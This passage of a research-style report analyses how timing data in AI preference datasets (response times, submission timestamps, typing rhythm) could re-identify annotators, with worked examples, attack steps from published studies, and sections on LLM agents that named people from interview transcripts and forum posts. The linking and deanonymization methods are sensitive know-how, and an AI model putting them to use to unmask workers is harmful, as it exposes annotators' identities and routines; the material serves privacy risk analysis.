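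These differences are a problem for trainers too. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries vary, their estimate of the shared boundary moves towards the lowest one in the pool. Suppose the two annotators in the table work in the same pool and both have a drift of 1. With the boundary set at 1, a vote cast in the quick annotator's average time would have a weight of 0.38, and one cast in the cautious annotator's average time would have a weight of about 0.005. The method would treat her caution as indifference and almost ignore her votes.

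To reduce this problem, they suggest grouping labellers by an observable feature, such as the task, the annotation interface or a demographic pool, and estimating one boundary per group. This would help only if people within a group are similar. The collector would also have to keep the grouping column, which an attacker could use too if it is demographic. The more annotators differ in speed, the more a trainer gains from knowing their identity or group.

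### ResponseRank and the MultiPref test

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, groups comparisons by annotator and sorts each group from the fastest judgment to the slowest. It then trains the reward model to predict larger differences in value for the faster judgments. Only the order within a group matters, so an annotator who is slow at everything does not distort the result.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed the grouping to benefit from response times. Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, divided the judgments into five groups, and multiplied each group's times by a different random factor to imitate differences in speed. A model trained only on choices predicted new choices with 76.3 percent accuracy. ResponseRank reached 77.7 percent with the groups but only 69.9 percent without them, so using the times while ignoring differences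 in speed was worse than not using them. The simulated differences were large, and the experiment does not show how much real annotators differ.

The test on real annotators' times used MultiPref. The researchers grouped the judgments by annotator and by eight buckets of text length, so each group contained one annotator's judgments on texts of similar length. They then split each group into rankings of at most two judgments. The paper's main text describes the grouping by annotator, a figure caption mentions the length buckets, and the appendix explains that the researchers used both.

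In two tests, response times were no more useful than random ordering for training a reward model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the model trained with response times scored 47.2 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for one trained on randomly ordered judgments and 52.6 percent for one trained on choices alone. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, the response-time model scored 72.4 percent, slightly better than choices alone at 70.9 percent, but random order scored 72.2 percent. A ranking based on how much annotators agreed with each other raised the RewardBench 2 score to 55.6 percent.

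Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the extra steps in MultiPref's task, which the recorded time includes. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it. Time spent reading, rating and writing is noise to a trainer who wants the strength of a preference, but it may contain a lot of information about the annotator. Response times that are useless for training could therefore still help to link records. But the extra steps could also make one person's times more erratic and harder to match, so the result doesn't settle whether timing data can re-identify annotators.

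### How many bits a response time provides

How much a person's speed identifies them depends on how widely people differ from each other, compared with how widely one person's own times vary. A simple model treats the logarithm of each response time as the person's typical value plus random variation, with both following a bell curve. Averaging n judgments divides the variance of the random part by n. The average then provides this many identifying bits:

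bits = ½ log2(1 + n × between-person variance / within-person variance)

The formula compares the spread of the observed averages across the pool with the spread that random variation alone would produce.

The following inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the standard deviation of log times is 0.35 between people and 0.6 within one person. An annotator one standard deviation slower than average would take about 1.4 times as long as usual, and a judgment one standard deviation slower than that annotator's norm would take about 1.8 times as long. For a pool of 227 people, the size of MultiPref's:

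| Judgments under one code | Bits from average speed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 196 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 108 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 38 |
| 184 (the MultiPref average) | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 12 |

The time spent on one judgment reveals almost nothing about who made it, which supports the approach of Echenique and colleagues as long as the collector drops the annotator codes. A few hundred judgments under one code narrow the pool of possible annotators considerably, but not nearly to one person. Doubling the number of judgments never adds more than half a bit of information, and under these assumptions it would take about 150,000 judgments to reach the 7.8 bits needed to single out a typical annotator by average speed.

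Annotators who work unusually fast or slowly are easier to identify. The timing of 100 judgments would provide about 8 bits of identifying information about an annotator three standard deviations slower than average, who takes nearly three times as long as most people. That is enough to single out one person among 227.

The table assumes that the attacker already knows everyone's typical speed exactly. If the attacker instead estimates it from a record of 100 judgments, and the anonymous record is the same length, the figure falls from 2.6 to about 2.1 bits. But the prompts and responses are usually in the same file as the times, so an attacker can remove some of the variation in each person's times by estimating how long each text takes most people and comparing each annotator with that norm. If this reduced the within-person standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.45, the average MultiPref record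 would provide 3.4 bits instead of 3.0.

An attacker could also measure traits other than average speed, such as how much extra time a person takes for each additional hundred words, how much they slow down on close comparisons, how much their speed varies, or how they speed up or tire during a session. Three independent traits, each as informative as average speed over 100 judgments, would together provide about 7.7 bits, close to the full amount. Real traits would provide less because they overlap.

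Weak behavioural measures can identify people when combined. In data from the Human Connectome Project, a large study of the brain and behaviour, participants were consistent enough for 37 behavioural measures to match 26 of 46 retested people to their earlier records among 1,189. Random guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The measures included more than timings, so the result gives little indication of how well response times would work alone.

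### Whether a person's speed stays the same

All of this depends on people keeping the same speed from one record to the next, which the papers on preference learning mostly assume or set aside. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* treats non-decision time as fixed for each person. Sawarni and colleagues attribute the boundary to the task as well as the individual, which suggests the same annotator could look different on another project. Echenique and colleagues warn that caution may vary over time.

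Suppose an annotator's typical speed shifts between two periods of work because of practice, a new interface or different pay, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 16 percent in either direction. Under the bits formula, the average MultiPref record would then provide 1.3 bits instead of 3.0. Even an unlimited number of judgments from one period would provide hardly more, because a shift that affects them all does not average out. The 1.3 figure is also illustrative, but it shows why measuring the stability of annotators' speed matters more than collecting longer records.

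None of the preference-learning papers above includes an attempt to identify anyone from their times, but MultiPref has the data needed for a first test. A researcher could divide each annotator's judgments into an earlier and a later half, adjust the times for text length, hide the annotator codes on the later half and try to match the halves. Under the illustrative inputs, with no shift between periods, average speed alone should rank the right person first a few percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for guessing. A much higher rate would mean that annotators differ more from one another, or individually vary less, than the example assumes.

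If the researcher split the data at random, judgments from the same sitting would end up in both halves, so a match might reflect tiredness on one evening instead of a lasting trait. The researcher should also give each half different prompts and check whether annotators specialise. MultiPref recruited some people for their expertise, and a specialist who judges long technical answers will look slow because of the work assigned to them. Specialisation would still help an attacker link records within one project, but not once the person moved to a different kind of task.

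## What timestamps reveal about shifts, habits and linked accounts

An attacker can compare response times only with other response times, but can also compare clock times with payroll logs, public posts or a housemate's memory, which all show when somebody was working. A long series of timestamps reveals a person's habits, and a single precise one may match an entry in another log.

### Time zones and daily routines

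Suppose a collector publishes submission times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) but leaves out each annotator's country. Over two months, one annotator submits judgments at most hours of the day but never between 17:30 and 01:30. If that gap is her night, she is halfway through it at 21:30 UTC. People who keep ordinary hours are halfway through their sleep at about 03:00, so her local time is probably about five and a half hours ahead of UTC, which points to India or Sri Lanka.

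The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption about sleep. Someone who goes to bed two hours later than most people would appear to live two time zones too far west. A nurse in Portugal who works nights and sleeps from 09:00 to 17:00 would appear to live in Hawaii.

Clock changes are a more reliable clue to where an annotator lives. In 2026, most of the United States and Canada moved their clocks forward on 8 March and the European Union on 29 March, while India and Japan made no change. An annotator who usually starts at 18:00 UTC but starts at 17:00 UTC from 29 March probably lives in Europe, whatever hours she sleeps.

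In the same series, work on weekday evenings and all day on Saturdays suggests a day job, a two-week gap in August suggests a holiday, and a gap every week from Friday evening to Saturday evening may reflect religious observance. These inferences require many timestamps under one code, and most users in the 2023 Chatbot Arena release left too few to show even a sleeping pattern. If a dataset already lists countries, the time zone adds almost nothing.

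### Matching habits between accounts

In *Digital Stylometry* (2016), Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy tested how well such habits link accounts. They found 5,612 people who had listed both a Twitter and a Facebook account on their Google Plus profiles, and collected a year of each person's posts from both sites. They then hid which accounts belonged together and tried to find each person's other account among all 5,612.

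In one study, researchers reduced the time of each post to its month, day of the month, day of the week and hour. That gives 74 possible values (12 + 31 + 7 + 24), which they treated like words in a text. Their best method gives two accounts a high score if someone who saw only one of these values, such as "2 a.m.", and guessed which account it came from would often mistake one for the other. Unusual hours count for more than common ones because fewer accounts share them.

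| Information used | Right account ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.02% |
| Posting times | 10% |
| Language | 27% |
| Both | 31% |

Matching accounts by posting times was about 500 times more accurate than guessing, but it still failed for nine people in ten. The right account ranked 1,458th on average, compared with 2,806th by chance, so for many people the times hardly narrowed the pool. Adding posting times to language raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Accuracy also depended heavily on the size of the pool. When Vosoughi and colleagues gave the combined method only 10 candidates for each of 100 accounts, it chose correctly 86 percent of the time.

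The social media users in this test chose when to post, and each had at least 20 posts on each site. Some may also have shared the same news on both sites at the same time, which would make them easier to match. Paid annotators work when a project has tasks, so the months and dates they work are probably more alike and would reveal more about the project than about the person. Timing habits are therefore likely to identify annotators less reliably than social media users, though they are still useful when combined with typed reasons.

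### Rebuilding a shift

Precise timestamps reveal more when the record also includes response times, because an attacker can subtract the response time from the timestamp to find when each judgment began. In this invented example, the first two columns come from the dataset and the attacker calculates the other two.

| Submitted | Response time | Began | Pause before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:04:10 | 3 min 50 s | 18:00:20 | |
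| 18:07:45 | 3 min 20 s | 18:04:25 | 15 s |
| 18:12:30 | 4 min 35 s | 18:07:55 | 10 s |
| 18:41:05 | 3 min 15 s | 18:37:50 | 25 min 20 s |
| 18:45:00 | 3 min 45 s | 18:41:15 | 10 s |

The annotator sat down at 18:00 and took a 25-minute break at 18:12. Without the response times, the attacker would see the gap but could not tell how much of it was a break or when the shift began. The method assumes that people do one task at a time. If someone opens five tasks in separate tabs, the calculated intervals overlap and the pauses disappear.

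A vendor that pays by the hour has a log of named people's shifts to compare with the timestamps. Suppose 227 annotators each start a shift at a random minute within the same eight-hour period. There are 480 possible minutes, so on average 0.47 of the other 226 people will start in the same minute as a given annotator. After two such days, an average of about 0.001 other people will match that annotator on both. In practice, many people start on the hour, so start times would identify people less precisely than this, but break and finish times would make up some of the difference.

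Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Trails?*, tested this kind of matching on social media accounts. Their attacker knows somebody's account on one site and wants to find the same person's account on another. The attacker also has the log of a tracking company whose code runs on both sites and which records visits under a pseudonym. The attack has three steps:

1. Take the times of the known account's public posts on one day.
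2. Find the pseudonyms in the tracking log that were active on the first site at all of those times, to within a minute.
3. Look up when those pseudonyms were active on the second site, and find the accounts there whose posts match.

The first site was Twitter, with 10,655 users, and the second was Weibo, a Chinese social network. The table shows how often the attack narrowed the accounts on the second site to one. Shi and colleagues did not run any other method on the same data, so the only baseline is random guessing, which would pick the right account out of 10,655 about 0.01 percent of the time.

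| Posts on the user's busiest day | Log does not separate posting from browsing | Log separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 72% | 86% |
| 10 | 77% | 85% |
| 20 | 78% | 91% |

These figures are far higher than the 10 percent for posting habits, but they come from a simulation. Shi and colleagues had no real tracking log, so they generated one from the posting times, and they paired Twitter and Weibo accounts artificially. A match was therefore certain to exist. The results show how often a few moments are unique in a pool of this size, not how often the attack would work on real people. The group with 20 posts had only 22 users.

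The real Twitter would also be far busier than the simulation. Shi and colleagues put its traffic at about 500 million tweets a day, or roughly 350,000 a minute, so the minute of a single post could not identify its author. Feedback datasets are closer in size to the simulation, or smaller. Among people with one post a day, those the attack identified were about twice as likely to have posted between 01:00 and 08:00 as those it missed, because few others were active then.

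Differences between clocks make matching harder in practice. When the simulated log was off by up to 10 seconds, matching with a tolerance of 5 seconds found the right account 1 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a tolerance of 10 seconds. An attacker who matches PRISM's published completion times with a marketplace's log would have to allow for a similar difference, but could estimate it from the data because it would probably be about the same for everyone.

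### Two pseudonyms within five minutes

An attacker can link two pseudonyms without any outside log if the same person uses them in one sitting. Conference reviewers, for example, often review several papers, with a different pseudonym on each, and many review them together. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2022) call this habit batching in *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums*.

An analysis of comments at a large computer science conference found that when someone commented on one paper and then on a different one, the second comment came within five minutes of the first 30.10 percent of the time. For two different people chosen at random, the chance that any of their comments fell within five minutes of each other was 0.66 percent.

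This matters because a senior reviewer who oversees some papers knows who reviews them, and may have submitted a paper of her own. Suppose ten people could have written an anonymous comment on her paper, and she considers them equally likely. Within five minutes of that comment, one of the ten comments on a paper she oversees, where she knows his name. The probability that he also wrote the comment on hers rises from 10 percent to

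0.301 / (0.301 + 9 × 0.0066) = 83.5%

The first number is the chance of such a coincidence if he wrote both comments, and 9 × 0.0066 accounts for the nine other possible authors. The coincidence is about 46 times likelier if one person wrote both, which is about 5.5 bits of evidence. If the comments are far apart in time, the probability that he wrote both falls only from 10 to about 7 percent.

Goldberg and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its two rates count slightly different things. The 30.10 percent is a share of pairs of consecutive comments, while the 0.66 percent is a share of pairs of people, counting all their comments. The chance that one particular comment falls close to another person's by accident is below 0.66 percent, which makes the attack stronger than the calculation suggests. But the chance that two comments by the same person are close together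 is below 30.10 percent if they were not consecutive, which makes the attack weaker. The conference kept its discussions private, so no author there could have carried out this attack.

Goldberg and colleagues tested linking edits by time on public data from Wikipedia. More than half of all edits in January 2022 came within five minutes of an edit by the same user to a different article. The site receives about 80 edits a minute, too many to link by time alone, so they looked only at 13,430 edits to articles about 21st-century American politicians. They ignored the usernames and assumed that two edits to different articles came from the same person if the edits were close enough in time.

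They describe the result as 85 percent accuracy in linking editors, but that figure is the share of pairs made by one user within five minutes that the attack found. Of the pairs it picked out, 80 percent were correct. It did not try to find pairs that the same person had made hours apart. It also linked edits made from a single account, and people who hide a second account may be more careful. Goldberg and colleagues also designed random delays to hide batching, which a later section on differential privacy covers.

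### An annotator with two pseudonyms

Suppose an attacker has submission times for A113 in one feedback project and K07 in another, who may be the same person. With the peer-review rates and 227 candidates instead of 10, one timing coincidence raises the probability that they are the same person from 0.4 percent to only about 17 percent. A second independent coincidence would raise it to about 90 percent. But the peer-review rates don't apply to annotation.

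Annotators submit far more often than reviewers comment. Someone who finishes a judgment every three minutes always has a submission within five minutes of any made by others working at the same time, so nearly every pair of people on the same evening shift would produce coincidences. The attacker would do better to compare whole sessions and look for one pseudonym starting just after the other stops.

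Suppose, for illustration, that each pseudonym has 10 sessions in a month, and that any session can start at any minute in a 12-hour day. Suppose also that if A113 and K07 are the same person, 30 percent of K07's sessions start within five minutes after one of A113's ends, the same as the peer-review rate. If they are different people, the chance is 0.23 percent per session. With 227 equally likely candidates, an attacker who sees at least two such handovers can conclude that A113 is K07 with a probability of about 94 percent. If everybody works in the same four evening hours, the probability falls to about 64 percent, because chance handovers become three times as common.

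The 30 percent is the least certain figure. Reviewers move between papers on one website, while an annotator may have to log out and switch to another company's tool, perhaps on a different day. Someone who runs two accounts against the rules might avoid using them back to back. The calculation also assumes that K07's owner is among the 227, which an attacker with two separate datasets would not know.

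Overlapping work is evidence about whether two codes belong to the same person, unlike the absence of batching in peer review. If the start and finish times show that A113 and K07 were both judging long texts throughout the same hour, they are probably two people. One person with two windows open could produce the same pattern, but the response times under both codes would then be unusually long.

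### Tokens that hide everything except the time

A collector could remove pseudonyms and use cryptography to check that each judgment comes from an approved annotator. Privacy Pass, a protocol that the internet company Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots, works this way. An issuer checks a visitor and gives their browser a token, which the browser later passes to a website as proof of the check. The cryptography prevents the issuer from recognising a token when somebody uses it.

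Privacy Pass does not hide when people receive and use tokens. In one version of the protocol, the browser requests a new token when it tries to open the website, so the issuer and the website log the same visitor almost simultaneously. If one company runs both, it can compare the logs. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes on traffic timing correlations for Cloudflare’s implementation of Privacy Pass*, had the AI model Claude simulate this comparison for one minute of traffic.

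Of about 53,000 simulated visits, only 1,770 used a new token, and the rest used tokens that browsers had stored earlier. Timing alone matched 31 visits with confidence, or 0.1 percent of all visits and nearly 2 percent of those with a new token. Adding two extra bits of information, such as the visitor's continent, raised the number to 395, or 22 percent of the visits with a new token.

Green warns that he barely checked the code or the analysis, which Claude also wrote up. The write-up wrongly says the simulation had as many requests per second as Cloudflare's real traffic. Its own figures are about 30 new tokens a second for the simulation and an estimated 3,000 for the full service. Matching at full scale would be harder because the attacker would need six or seven more bits of information to reduce the crowd to the simulated size.

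The Privacy Pass standard, published in 2024 by the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, already describes this weakness. It warns that an attacker can use timing to narrow down who a visitor could be. When one company both issues and accepts the tokens, the standard requires that receiving a token and using it be separated in time or space. Storing tokens for later use separates the two steps in time, and an anonymising service that hides the visitor's connection separates them in space.

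A feedback tool would be much more exposed than Cloudflare because it has few users. If it issued one token a minute on average, another request would fall within a given two-second window only about 3 percent of the time. The operator could then link almost every judgment to the login that preceded it, even if the cryptography worked. To prevent this, annotators would need to collect their tokens well in advance, for example a week's supply at once.

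### Day numbers in place of dates

Some data collectors replace real dates with relative ones, such as "day 12", so that nobody can match the records to outside events. The publishers of YJMob100K, a dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, did this for its 75 days and also disguised the locations. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both the dates and the locations. They first identified the city as Nagoya by comparing where people gathered with public population maps.

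To recover the dates, Mishra and colleagues counted the people active in each half hour of each day in the ten busiest residential areas. A clustering program sorted the days into two groups, one with sharp morning and evening peaks, as on working days, and one without. The groups followed a regular pattern of five working days and two days off, which showed that day 0 was a Sunday. Days 1, 8, 29, 37 and 50 also looked like days off. The researchers compared this sequence with Japanese public holidays from 2015 to 2024, and only 15 September 2019 fitted as the starting date. Day 37 was especially useful because it was a Tuesday, the day of the emperor's enthronement ceremony.

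Other events confirmed the result. Activity collapsed on day 27, which would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. Crowds at an exhibition centre in Nagoya also peaked on the dates of six public events there.

This method needs a large group of people who share the same holidays. A few hundred annotators in several countries, working on a two-week project, would probably not leave a clear enough pattern. But feedback data contain other clues to the date. A conversation with a named model can't be older than the model's release, and users ask about the news.

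An attacker who only wants to link records may not need the real dates. Day numbers preserve the gaps between events, so shifts, breaks and handovers between two pseudonyms look the same as before if the collector moved everyone's times by the same amount. Moving each pseudonym's times by a different amount would hide the handovers, but it would not protect a person from someone who knows when one of their sessions took place and can therefore calculate how far the collector moved the others.

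## From a match to a named person

To identify the person behind a pseudonym like A113, an attacker needs a sample from someone whose name they know, such as typing from a signed-in account or an entry in a payroll log. They must then distinguish that person from everyone else who could have produced the pseudonymous record. This gets harder as the number of possible people grows, even with a method that compares two samples well.

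### Why a good comparison can make a poor search

A bank verifying a customer's identity makes one comparison, so a 1 percent false match rate applies only once. In a search, each wrong person in the pool has a 1 percent chance of passing. The table applies the best desktop model from the Keystroke Verification Challenge to pools of increasing size. The model misses 11.96 percent of true matches at a 1 percent false match rate and 44.17 percent at a 0.1 percent rate.

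| People in the pool | Wrong people who pass (1% setting) | Share of matches that are right | Wrong people who pass (0.1% setting) | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 2.3 | 28% | 0.2 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% | 1 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% | 10 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 100 | 0.6% |

The share of matches that are correct is the true person's chance of passing divided by the expected number of people who pass. In the first row, at the 1 percent setting, that is 0.88 / (0.88 + 2.26), or about 28 percent.

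These figures assume that the attacker has five typed sentences from every named person and that the pool has the same error rates as the challenge. The second assumption overstates the attacker's accuracy, because the challenge's single-sitting samples are easier to match than real feedback.

The figures also assume that the right person is in the pool, which an attacker often can't know. Suppose the attacker searches 227 named people at the 0.1 percent setting and names someone only when exactly one person passes. If the right person is always in the pool, 85 percent of the names the attacker gives will be correct. That share falls to 63 percent if the right person is in the pool half the time, and to 21 percent if they are there one time in ten.

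### A search of 100,000 typists

In *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic*, Morales, Acien and colleagues (2020) ran what is apparently still the largest published search of this kind. They wanted to link the accounts of people who spread false news about COVID-19 under several names. They trained a network on keystroke data from 68,000 people in the Aalto desktop collection and tested it on the other 100,000.

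Each person had typed 15 sentences. Morales and colleagues treated 10 of them as writing under the person's real name and the other five as anonymous posts. The software compared each anonymous typist with each named candidate by averaging the distances between the vectors for all 50 pairs of sentences. It then ranked the candidates from closest to furthest.

| Result | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
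|---|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first | 26.4% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Ranked first, country known | 52.6% | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| Right person in the first 100 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 31.3% |
| In the first 100, country known | 99.9% | 88.1% | 58.8% |

A rank-1 accuracy of 1.8 percent is 1,800 times better than guessing, and Morales and colleagues point out that it amounts to 1,800 people whom software could identify automatically. But the method always returns a match, so it would also have given wrong names for the other 98,200 people, without indicating which names were right.

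The model ruled people out about equally well in the two larger pools. The closest 1 percent of candidates included the right person 73.1 percent of the time in the pool of 10,000 and 74.2 percent of the time in the pool of 100,000. That 1 percent is a shortlist of 100 people in the first pool and 1,000 in the second. Pool size also had little effect on TypeNet's EER, which rose by only about a twentieth when Acien and colleagues tested it on 100,000 desktop typists instead of 1,000.

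Knowing the typist's country helped about as much as making the pool ten times smaller. Most volunteers lived in the United States, so knowing the country probably ruled out few candidates for a typist there but nearly all of them for a typist from a country with a handful of volunteers.

The 2020 figures understate how well typing rhythm can now identify people. In 2021, Acien and colleagues reached a rank-1 accuracy of 67.4 percent among 1,000 desktop typists, or 84.0 percent when they knew the typist's country. Most of the improvement came from training on triplets of sequences, since the same network trained on pairs reached only 29.4 percent. On phones, the best accuracy was 25.5 percent. They did not search larger pools, and nobody seems to have published a search of 10,000 or more people with a newer model.

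These results may not carry over to real work. In the same paper, Acien and colleagues applied TypeNet, without retraining it, to typing that 91 people produced over about two years of uncontrolled computer use. The EER was 26.8 percent, compared with 2.2 percent on the copied Aalto sentences. At the EER threshold, about 61 of the 226 wrong people in a MultiPref-sized pool would pass as a match. Using more typing from each person lowered the EER to 17.2 percent, and another team that trained its model on these data reached about 10 percent. An annotator's typed reasons over several months are probably more like this typing than like 15 copied sentences.

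One study did link typing across real websites. Kuruvilla and Daley (2023), in *Spotting Fake Profiles in Social Networks via Keystroke Dynamics*, recorded 26 people as they wrote 468 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X. When the known samples came from one network and the new posts from another, average accuracy was between 79 and 92 percent. However, singling out one person among 26 takes only 4.7 bits of information, compared with 16.6 bits among 100,000.

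### Combining clues

An attacker can usually combine several clues. If two clues are independent, the share of wrong people who match both is the product of the shares who match each, which is the same as adding the clues' bits. Suppose the Portuguese nurse from the earlier invented record is one of 100,000 people on a labelling marketplace. The shares for country, expertise and speed are also invented.

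| Clue | Share of wrong people who fit | Wrong people left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99,999 |
| Typing rhythm, 1% setting | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Country | 1 in 8 | 125 |
| Nursing expertise | 1 in 50 | 2.5 |
| Speed of judgment, in four bands | 1 in 4 | 0.6 |

The nurse passes the typing test 88 percent of the time, so a person who fits all four clues is the nurse with a probability of about 58 percent. Without the speed band, the probability would be 26 percent. A clue that would be nearly useless alone can therefore matter a good deal once stronger clues have cut the pool to a few people. The 58 percent figure holds only if response times reliably place her in the right band, which would take many judgments.

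Real clues overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller. Typing rhythm partly reflects a person's native language, which partly reflects their country. The gain from country in the Morales experiment already allows for this overlap, because the researchers measured the gain instead of multiplying shares. Feedback tools could also collect clues that the experiment left out. The Aalto page saved each volunteer's browser and screen resolution, as Stragapede and colleagues note, and these would help to link accounts on the same device.

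### Names from text alone

An attacker who can read what somebody wrote may not need timing data. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI system asked professionals how they use AI. The 125 scientists among them each described a recent research project.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the 24 interview transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for the publications. Li checked its most confident matches by hand and concluded that six were right. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee, while a joint paper only narrows the search to its authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

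In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same interviews, although they say nobody can fully verify the matches. In their other tests, they knew the right answers. One test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers turned each person's posts into a description, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no name when it was unsure. Each profile cost between one and four dollars.

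A further test resembled the typing search. Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program finds the 100 summaries most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A third, more capable model checks the choice and states how confident it is.

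The text attack identified 68.3 percent of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2 percent in the full pool of 89,000, at a confidence threshold where 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Rank-1 accuracy from typing rhythm fell from 26.4 to 1.8 percent over a similar range of pool sizes. The text attack's test was also stricter, since it allowed only 10 percent of the names given to be wrong, while the typing test set no limit on wrong answers.

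Matching by text loses less accuracy in large pools because text can contain many clues, such as an employer, a city and a hobby, and longer texts contain more. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the attack found 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their data, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Most Chatbot Arena users have two or three conversations each, so they would presumably be hard to identify this way, while the heaviest users would be much easier.

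Neither study used preference records. Lermen and colleagues caution that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than those who want to stay anonymous. But the attack improved when the models spent more effort on reasoning, so stronger models would probably find more people.

### Worker IDs

Sometimes a single field is enough to identify someone by name. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, have a fixed 14-character ID. In 2013, Lease and colleagues pointed out that Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its sites, so a Google search for it could bring up the person's product reviews, which might reveal who they were.

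Eight years later, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) were still warning researchers about this in *Beyond Fair Pay*, citing a 2015 paper that printed worker IDs in a figure. They found 703 papers at three leading language-processing conferences that relied on crowdworkers, with 80 percent of the tasks run on Mechanical Turk. They also note that Mechanical Turk automatically gives researchers the time each worker spent on a task, which may itself reveal something about the worker.

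They advise replacing worker IDs with codes that nobody can map back to the originals. A code calculated from the ID by a public formula would not meet this standard, because any researcher with a list of IDs from an earlier project could apply the formula to each one and look for the results in the published file.

### What timing adds to the rest of the record

When a record includes text the person wrote, timing mostly helps to choose between the last few candidates. Suppose a text search has left two equally likely people, and the response times are eight times as likely to have come from one of them as from the other, which is 3 bits of evidence. The probability for that person rises from 50 to 89 percent. In the earlier illustration, average speed provided about 3 bits for a typical MultiPref record.

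Typing rhythm could help rule out most of the wrong accounts that a text search leaves. In another of the Reddit tests, the right account was among the 15 most similar out of 10,000 about 80 percent of the time, but the search program often failed to put it first. At the 1 percent setting, typing rhythm would let through an average of only 0.14 of the 14 wrong accounts on such a shortlist. However, the attacker would need key times for both accounts, and only the sites where the person typed could have logged them.

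The prompts in preference data may not help an attacker, since the collector often writes them or generates them with a model. If an annotator only clicks on a response to such a prompt, or the collector deletes any reasons the annotator typed, the record has no personal text. The attacker then has only the choices, the times and any demographic fields. Response times worth 3 bits would reduce a pool of 100,000 people to about 12,500, so they could not identify anyone on their own. Clock times are more dangerous in this case because an attacker can match them with a shift log without any text.

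### Where each attacker would get a named sample

| Attacker | Named samples | Size of the pool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Activity on signed-in accounts | Everyone with an account | It may not have logged keystrokes |
| Vendor or employer | Payroll, shift logs, qualification tests | Its own workers, often a few hundred | The client may own the labelling tool and its logs |
| AI developer | Activity on its own chatbot's accounts | Possibly millions | The shared feedback may lack key times and text |
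| Member of the public | Signed posts, or knowing when somebody worked | Anyone | Hardly any named typing samples or response times exist in public |

A vendor has the easiest search because its pool is small and it has a name for everyone in it. It often holds the list that links codes to workers, so it may not need timing data. Timing would matter if a client had assigned new codes, or if the vendor wanted to know which of its workers had also joined a competitor's project. In a pool of 227, about 71 percent of typing matches at the 0.1 percent setting would be correct, and shift logs could confirm many of them.

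A platform has better data but many more candidates. Among a million account holders, a 1 percent false-match rate would produce about 10,000 wrong matches. The platform would first have to narrow the pool by IP address, device or country, and those fields might identify the person without typing rhythm. A developer that receives another company's feedback has the same large pool and usually less data for each person.

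Named samples are hardest to find for response times, because in practice only a vendor, platform or client has seen how quickly a named person judges pairs of chatbot answers. A member of the public would have to rely on text or clock times.

### The sceptic's case

Timing data may add little to the risk from feedback records. If the records include the text, it identifies people far better than timing does, and if they include worker IDs or IP addresses, an attacker has an easier route. Typing rhythm may also be too unreliable. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) compared three approaches and concluded that rhythm alone is too inaccurate for authentication, although measuring how hard people press would help.

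The sceptic can also point out that there is no known case of someone re-identifying a preference annotator or chatbot user from timing alone. Lermen and colleagues review earlier attacks that identified people from film ratings, social connections, group memberships and a forum's flawed system of usernames, but none of these attacks relied on timing alone. The keystroke studies and the work on text don't report such a case either.

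The lack of cases is weak evidence, though. A platform that linked its own accounts by typing rhythm would have little reason to publish this, and the people affected would have no way to notice. Such attacks are also hard for researchers to test, because they need records whose true owners they know. The sceptic's argument is strongest for a stranger with a public file, who could usually identify people more easily from the text. It is much weaker for vendors and platforms, which have named samples and can narrow the candidates to a few hundred people.

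A second reply is that nobody can recall a published dataset, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep a copy even if the publisher removes the files. Li told Anthropic about the attack within a day of the interviews' release and suggested taking them down, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The risk also grows with time. The paper discussed in a seventh interview was probably still under review, and Li expects that its publication could make the interviewee identifiable.

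This reply applies more to some timing data than to others. Typing samples become less useful for matching over time, as Parkinson and colleagues found for passwords, and response times may too. Clock times do not go out of date. If a file records that someone submitted a judgment at 22:47:09 on 11 March 2026, a person with the matching shift log can link it to a worker years later.

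## When the law counts timing data as anonymous

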